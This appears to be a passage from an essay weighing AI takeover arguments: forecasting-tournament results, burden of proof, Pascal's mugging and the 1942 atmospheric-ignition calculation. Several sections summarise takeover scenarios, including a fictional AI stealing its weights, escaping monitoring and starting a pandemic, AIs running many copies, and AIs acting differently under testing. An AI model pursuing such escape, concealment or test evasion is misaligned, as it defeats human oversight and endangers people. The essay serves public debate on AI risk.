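Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because it is hard to kill everyone. They argued that an AI that killed most people would still have to find the survivors in remote places, and might have no reason to do so. One sceptic asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI might kill everyone even if their deaths were not its goal, either by using up the resources they live on or by removing them because they could interfere with its plans.

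To test how much the difficulty of killing the last survivors mattered, the researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave 1 percent, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, so that difficulty explained part of their low estimate. But the median concerned participant gave 32 percent, and the gap in percentage points was larger than for existential catastrophe.

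They also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Sceptics tended to say that a catastrophe needs a long series of things to go wrong, while concerned participants tended to say that survival needs a long series of things to go right. Which framing someone uses can matter more than any of the individual probabilities. If a catastrophe requires four failures, each with a 30 percent chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent. If survival requires four successes, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent, which leaves a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. The pessimist here is more hopeful about each step than the optimist, who gives each only a 70 percent chance of going well. Multiplying probabilities can't settle their main disagreement, which is about whether a single failure is enough to cause disaster.

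Each group also trusted its own authorities. The concerned group's most valuable question with an answer by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Soares and Ngo, would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median estimate in the concerned group would fall to 6 percent, but the median among sceptics would not change. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5 percent or more. Relying on these authorities is reasonable if they change their minds because of good evidence, but it means that the same news may persuade one group and not the other.

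The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. That question is closer to takeover than the one about existential catastrophe, though some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

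### How much anyone could settle by 2030

The charge that nobody can test the dispute is too strong, because both groups named results that would change their minds and said by how much. But most of their disagreement is about the decades after 2030, the aims of systems that do not exist yet, and which kinds of argument to trust.

Arithmetic explains part of the small effect. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a one in ten chance of it ever reaching 1 percent, because a one in ten chance of 1 percent already averages out to 0.1 percent. Anyone with an estimate that low must expect it to stay low, whether or not it is correct. The researchers asked about each crux separately, so the study doesn't show what would happen if several alarming results, or several reassuring ones, arrived together.

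With 22 participants, a few different recruits could have changed which questions ranked highest. The institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Some participants also changed their answers considerably when they had more time. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. In the hour-long version the figure was 17 percent, which is lower than they would give if no such disasters occurred. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

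Participants also picked the questions in the spring of 2023, and one has already shown how hard it was to choose well. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a problem on a short list of famous mathematical problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance, compared with the concerned group's 10 percent. The list includes the Millennium Prize problems, and AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, as the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Yet the participants had said that such a result would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic's would be 0.12 percent instead of 0.10, and the median concerned participant's would be slightly lower than without it. By both groups' own account, then, this spectacular result is almost no evidence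 about catastrophe.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament from which the institute drew its sceptics has a longer record. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, events have now settled 38 of the 172 questions.

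The institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across those 38. The experts had given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every extinction risk in the tournament, so the more worried group was about as accurate overall as the less worried group.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry, reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to the results AI systems later achieved on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The AI experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025,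 so the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, made the larger error on this question.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

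| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability, as METR measures it | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
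| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. These results suit his case, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he also reports that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that his own forecast of AI revenue may prove too high.

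Some people expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, the forecast whose ending Pinker ridiculed, contained many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had forecast, and in July they revised this to about 75 percent. At the revised rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. They graded their own work, but the error they found is much smaller than expecting a result in 2054 that arrived in 2026. The forecast also shows that people who fear a takeover can make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

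### Whether a poor short-term record should lower trust

If superforecasters underestimated AI for several years, it is tempting to conclude that they have underestimated the danger as well. How much that follows depends on what their estimates of the danger rest on. Suppose a sceptic reaches 0.1 percent by multiplying the chances that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will exist by 2100, that it would then try to cause a catastrophe, and that it would succeed:

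40% × 5% × 5% = 0.1%

Fast progress in mathematics and programming is a good reason to raise the 40 percent. But even if the sceptic raises it to 90 percent, their estimate of the overall risk is about 0.2 percent. A concerned participant who agrees on 90 percent but gives 50 percent for each of the other two chances gets 22.5 percent. In this example, the forecasting record brings the two to agree on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but they still disagree about the risk nearly as much as before because they differ on the claims about motive and ability.

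The record could still matter indirectly. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. If someone relied on that assumption to forecast AI benchmarks and was badly wrong, they have reason to trust it less when estimating how quickly people would respond to a dangerous AI. But the same assumption worked well for employment and economic output. The misses are also less independent than they look. Anyone who expected AI to improve at its older, slower rate would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, so five such errors should count as closer to one mistake than to five separate ones.

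By the same reasoning, concerned forecasters' greater accuracy on benchmarks does little to support their views about motive. Their record on how society reacts to AI is more relevant to their estimates of risk, and there they were too pessimistic. In the spring of 2023, three of them found that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, and they lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, one from 60 to 30 percent.

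## Who must supply a mechanism, and what it costs to wait for one

If the two camps can settle so little by 2030, people will have to decide what to do about AI while they still disagree about the danger. Some defenders of the takeover claim therefore argue that demanding a mechanism before acting is a mistake. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, people can drop their precautions, having lost only some time and money. But if they wait for a mechanism and an AI takes over, they can't correct the mistake, because there may be only one critical try. Someone can make this argument without thinking takeover is likely, as long as they think missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm.

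### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that they should. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

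Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to experiments on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in animals. Some animals get cancer without any exposure, so researchers have to choose how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to blame a harmless chemical but more likely to clear a harmful one. With a given experiment, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so they need a better experiment to reduce both.

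Demanding a mechanism before worrying about AI is a strict standard that protects people from false alarms but makes them more likely to miss a real danger.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough to inoculate monkeys but too low to inoculate children, so nobody can say whether it is high enough without knowing how the vaccine will be used.

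Rudner had expected this answer, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the figure is right. Douglas adds that before researchers report anything, they make many judgements that the people who use their results never see, such as whether to trust doubtful data. The same is true of AI forecasts. But Douglas agrees with Hempel that value judgements have no direct place in an argument about what is true. The harm a takeover would do is not evidence that one will happen. A person who puts the risk at 1 percent can support precautions without pretending that it is 20 percent.

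### A rule for deciding whether to act

A simple rule keeps the belief and the decision apart:

act if p × r × L > C

Here p is the risk of takeover, r is the share of that risk that a precaution would remove, L is the loss if a takeover happens, and C is the cost of the precaution. In this example, C is 1 unit and r is a tenth. The table gives p × r × L for the median estimates of the concerned participants and the sceptics at the end of the 2023 study. Those estimates were for existential catastrophe, not takeover, but they are adequate for an example.

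| Estimate of the risk | Loss of 100 units | Loss of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (concerned) | 2 | 200 |
| 0.12% (sceptic) | 0.012 | 1.2 |

With a loss of 100 units, the concerned participant should act and the sceptic should not. With a loss of 10,000, both should act.

To make these units concrete, suppose that in a takeover people would lose everything they would otherwise produce over the next century. That loss is 100 times the cost of a precaution that takes a full year of the world's output, and 10,000 times the cost of one that takes 1 percent of a year's output. So the sceptic has reason to support the cheaper precaution and oppose the more expensive one, provided that each removes a tenth of the risk. Even the cheaper one is only just worthwhile, because its benefit would exactly equal its cost at an estimate of 0.10 percent, where the median sceptic began the study.

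The difference in potential harm therefore lowers the probability of takeover at which people should act, but they still have to estimate how likely takeover is. The defenders' reply supports modest precautions well, but it doesn't show that a sceptic should accept a worldwide ban.

A false alarm is also harder to correct than the reply suggests. If a pause in AI research delays a cure by ten years, ending the pause won't bring back the people who died in the meantime. Governments that build a system to monitor every large computer may keep it after the reason for it is gone. Anyone using the rule should count these harms in C.

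### The burden of proof

The philosopher Huw Price argues that people who want to set aside the fear of AI need a much stronger case than people who want others to take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing the fear would do more harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) criticises a *Nature* editorial for dismissing fears of an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Following Douglas, he compares hospitals with courts, which guard against different mistakes. An emergency room examines many people who turn out to be healthy so as not to miss a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent.

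Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price acknowledges that experts on AI are more divided than those engineers were. Another difference favours the critics, which is that the engineers had a mechanism. They knew which part was at risk and why, so they could recommend a simple precaution, waiting for a warmer day.

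Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could destroy the species. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 percent is about 12,000 times as high. If Price's limit is right, most sceptics in the study have not given a reason to stop worrying. But nobody could show that a system not yet built carries a risk that small, so in practice the limit would rule out building it. The limit also leaves out risks that AI might reduce.

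*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that the burden is on developers to show that their technology is safe when they release it and for as long as it runs. A legal article, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), takes a similar position. It argues that the precautionary principle in international law, which covers scientifically uncertain dangers, could in theory require governments to regulate AI while scientists still disagree about the risk.

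A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A court can acquit a defendant without finding him innocent, and a government can refuse to license an AI without finding that it would take over. So the burden depends on what a person is asking for. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they must provide strong evidence that it would. A company that wants permission to build a superintelligence must provide strong evidence that it will be safe. Neither can meet its burden by pointing out that the other has failed.

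### Pascal's mugging

Anyone can get the answer they want from the rule by making the loss large enough. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon demands a man's wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. The man thinks there is a one in a billion chance that this is true, but a trillion deaths at those odds is 1,000 deaths on average, which is much worse than losing a wallet. If the man hesitates, the stranger can threaten to kill more people.

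The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite reward makes it worth living as a believer however unlikely it is that God exists. Jeffrey found the same pattern in one of Plato's dialogues, where Socrates defends looking for knowledge even if the search may be hopeless. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units and a wasted search loses 1, searching is worthwhile at odds of one in a thousand. That reasoning is fine when the stakes are limited, but it goes wrong when they are unlimited, because the evidence no longer affects the decision.

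A similar problem arose with particle colliders. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined the fear that an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the risk was below 2 in 100 million and called this a safe limit. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this limit allows for as many as 120 deaths on average. He calculated that meeting the usual standards for radiation would require a risk below about one in 10^15 a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Counting them could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower. Kent was right that the physicists had made their limit sound more reassuring than it was. But he also admitted that it may be impossible to justify so much confidence about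 a new experiment. If so, no new experiment could meet his standard, and it would not help in choosing between them.

Price answers Pascal's mugging by arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of most of them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are much too pessimistic, still puts the risk at 2.6 percent and calls the situation dire. The argument is less convincing against the sceptic in the 2023 study who settled on 0.00001 percent. Even with a loss of 10,000 units, that estimate gives a benefit of only 0.0001, and the sceptic can reasonably reject raising the assumed loss just to push the benefit above 1.

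Another answer is that enormous stakes count on both sides. If L includes trillions of future lives, a tiny chance that a precaution makes things worse matters as much as an equally tiny chance that it makes them better. The man with the wallet has no better reason to think that paying will save a trillion people than that it will doom them. Ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million, as some people would prefer, would let a laboratory run a thousand experiments that are each just under the limit but together carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

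### The double bind over scenarios

Defenders of AI takeover arguments complain that critics accuse them of appealing to magic when they describe no scenario, but call it science fiction and pick out its least likely details when they do describe one.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells an illustrative story about an AI named Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes how Sable steals a copy of its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and runs the copy where nobody can monitor it. Sable gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, then turns itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, adds that the virus seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people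 then need the AI to cure.

Jakub Kraus finds it implausible that, in the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, concedes that some of its favourite ideas, such as weapons made with nanotechnology, sound too much like science fiction to be ideal for winning people over. He says Yudkowsky and Soares try to tell the truth as they see it, whether or not it is good strategy.

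The complaint is fair only against someone who would reject any scenario. Hattiangadi and Pinker raised different objections, since Hattiangadi wanted to know what operations the machines would carry out, while Pinker could not believe the ones *AI 2027* described. Even a single critic can consistently ask for a mechanism and then reject a bad one.

Still, a takeover can be likelier than any one story about it, and even an unlikely story can show that a route exists. Many critics miss this and draw the wrong conclusion from an implausible story. A fire inspector might tell a hotel owner how a fire could start in the kitchen, pass through a door that the staff prop open, and climb the stairs to the bedrooms. That exact fire will probably never happen, but the owner learns that smoke can reach the bedrooms and that shutting the door would help against any fire on the ground floor. The inspector's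 story would fail if an essential step were impossible, for instance if the stairs did not lead to the bedrooms, but not just because the fire might start in the laundry instead.

By the same standard, a takeover story is useful if each essential step is possible, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. Vivid details can mislead people into thinking the story is more probable than the general claim.

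Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, avoided much of this trouble in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* by describing a general way AIs could take over rather than a specific plot. He argued that AIs no smarter than people might win because there would be so many of them, since the computers needed to train the first one could then run hundreds of millions of copies. The argument doesn't require a virus or microscopic factories. Critics can check his figure against the supply of chips and ask what the copies would control.

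A better account of how an AI would win might change fewer minds than both sides expect. Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6 percent by multiplying five probabilities:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%

The five figures are the chances that people build a superintelligence, that ordinary training fails to give it safe aims, that better methods fail too, that people don't catch it and shut it down in time, and that it is then able to defeat humanity. Harms objects that listing enough stages, each with a moderate probability, can make anything look unlikely, and that the list leaves out other routes to disaster. He also thinks it counts some grounds for hope twice. These are good objections, but only the last figure is directly about whether an AI could win. If a perfect takeover scenario raised it from 80 to 100 percent, the total would rise only to 3.2 percent. The doubt about takeover rests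 mainly on the expectation that people will give AIs safe aims, or catch the ones that lack them.

### Different stories call for different precautions

A better reason for critics to ask for a mechanism is that without one, it is hard to tell which precaution would work. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, makes this case in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She argues that the details matter because slightly different takeover stories lead to very different policies.

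Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Clara Collier traces this proposal to their beliefs that the danger will come from a single AI, that other systems will be unable to monitor or counter it, and that it will improve its own code so much that its number of chips will hardly matter. Most other researchers who fear a takeover expect something more gradual. Even the supporters of *AI 2027*, she writes, think that several competing AIs will gain power over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. Those researchers want to keep studying AIs as they improve. That work will fail when it matters most if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but if the others are right, a ban would stop useful research and do great damage to the economy.

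A precaution can also increase the danger. Harms expects that if an AI caused a frightening disaster, governments would probably shut down civilian superintelligence research and then race each other to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably raise the risk.

Suppose there are two takeover stories, each equally likely to be the right one. A ban would remove 40 percent of the risk in the first story but add 20 percent in the second, and close monitoring would do the reverse. For someone who doesn't know which story is right, either policy removes on average

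0.5 × 40% − 0.5 × 20% = 10%

of the risk. If he puts the risk at 5 percent and the loss at 100 units, the benefit is 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so he should adopt neither. If he found out which story was right, he could choose the policy that removes 40 percent of the risk, and the benefit would be 2. Here the mechanism makes the difference between acting and not acting, even though his estimate of the risk never changes.

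Some precautions would help in many takeover scenarios. Kraus uses Sable's plot to identify where obstacles could be placed. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for Sable to steal its weights, and at biology laboratories it would make it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap language models could monitor the memory and messages of stronger ones for signs of plotting. Several of these measures would also hinder human thieves and terrorists, so they may be worth paying for even if no AI ever tries to take over.

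People can also wait, if the danger allows it. The Argument's reviewer explains Yudkowsky's impatience by saying that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, the airline should ground it before engineers run their tests. But engineers know what to look for in a plane and can usually finish in days. Nobody knows what test would show that a superintelligence is safe, so nobody knows how long the wait would have to be.

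For the concerned participant with a 20 percent estimate and a loss of 100 units, acting now brings a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1. Suppose that two years of research would have a 10 percent chance of showing that there is no danger. Waiting would then save 0.1 units on average, since people would avoid paying for a useless precaution one time in ten. If only half a percentage point of the 20 percent risk falls within those two years, waiting gives up protection worth 0.005 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.05, so it is better to wait. If five percentage points fall within them, it gives up 0.5, and it is better to act now. (This assumes that people could still act just as cheaply and effectively after two years.)

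Whether people can safely wait for proof therefore depends largely on how suddenly the danger could arrive. The Argument's reviewer agrees that they can't if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but considers that scenario the weakest part of the book's case.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

Physicists once faced a demand to show that a new technology would not destroy the world, and they largely met it. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction in its nitrogen. Robert Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to be certain. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did a calculation. In an interview published in *Bethe,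 Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and never thought of it during the first test in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, which heats the air around them and may make more nuclei fuse. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. So the three physicists calculated

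safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

at a range of temperatures. Above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor fell as the temperature rose, but it stayed above 1 throughout. Where they lacked measurements they chose pessimistic assumptions, and later experiments showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than they had supposed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

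They did not give a probability, though Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended more work. In 1953 Rudner wondered how sure the bomb's makers had needed to be before they went ahead. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, from an interview with Compton, that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure. Bethe thought Compton had made it up, and on another occasion said that Buck had misunderstood him. Kent recommends that people agree on an acceptable level of risk well before any such experiment, with the help of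 experts who have no stake in it.

The physicists did not wait for complete evidence either. Oak Ridge National Laboratory did not build an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion until the early 1950s, years after the first nuclear explosions. The experimenters did not know at the time why anyone wanted the measurements.

Bethe could do the calculation because Teller had named a process, rather than saying only that the bomb might somehow destroy the world. The process obeyed laws that physicists already understood, and a single ratio determined whether it would spread. They could measure how a few nuclei behaved without endangering the atmosphere. Even so, they checked only the reactions they thought of. Michael Wiescher and Karlheinz Langanke point out that the 1946 report left out a reaction that bombs do cause in the air, in which neutrons turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the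 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere. This reaction posed no danger of setting the air on fire, but the omission shows that experts can overlook a reaction even in a system as simple as hot air.

For AI, nobody has a ratio like the safety factor. It would have to compare how fast an AI could get past human defences with how fast people could strengthen them, and Forethought's estimates of how quickly software could improve cover only a small part of that. Evidence is also more dangerous to collect. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that even indirect evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which adds to any risk. The paper therefore uses theory to examine what a model would have to include before people could use it to judge whether an argument for extinction is sound.

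Researchers can still test weaker AIs for particular abilities, much as the physicists at Oak Ridge tested particular reactions. But an AI may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas nitrogen nuclei that collide at a given energy behave the same way in an accelerator as in a fireball.
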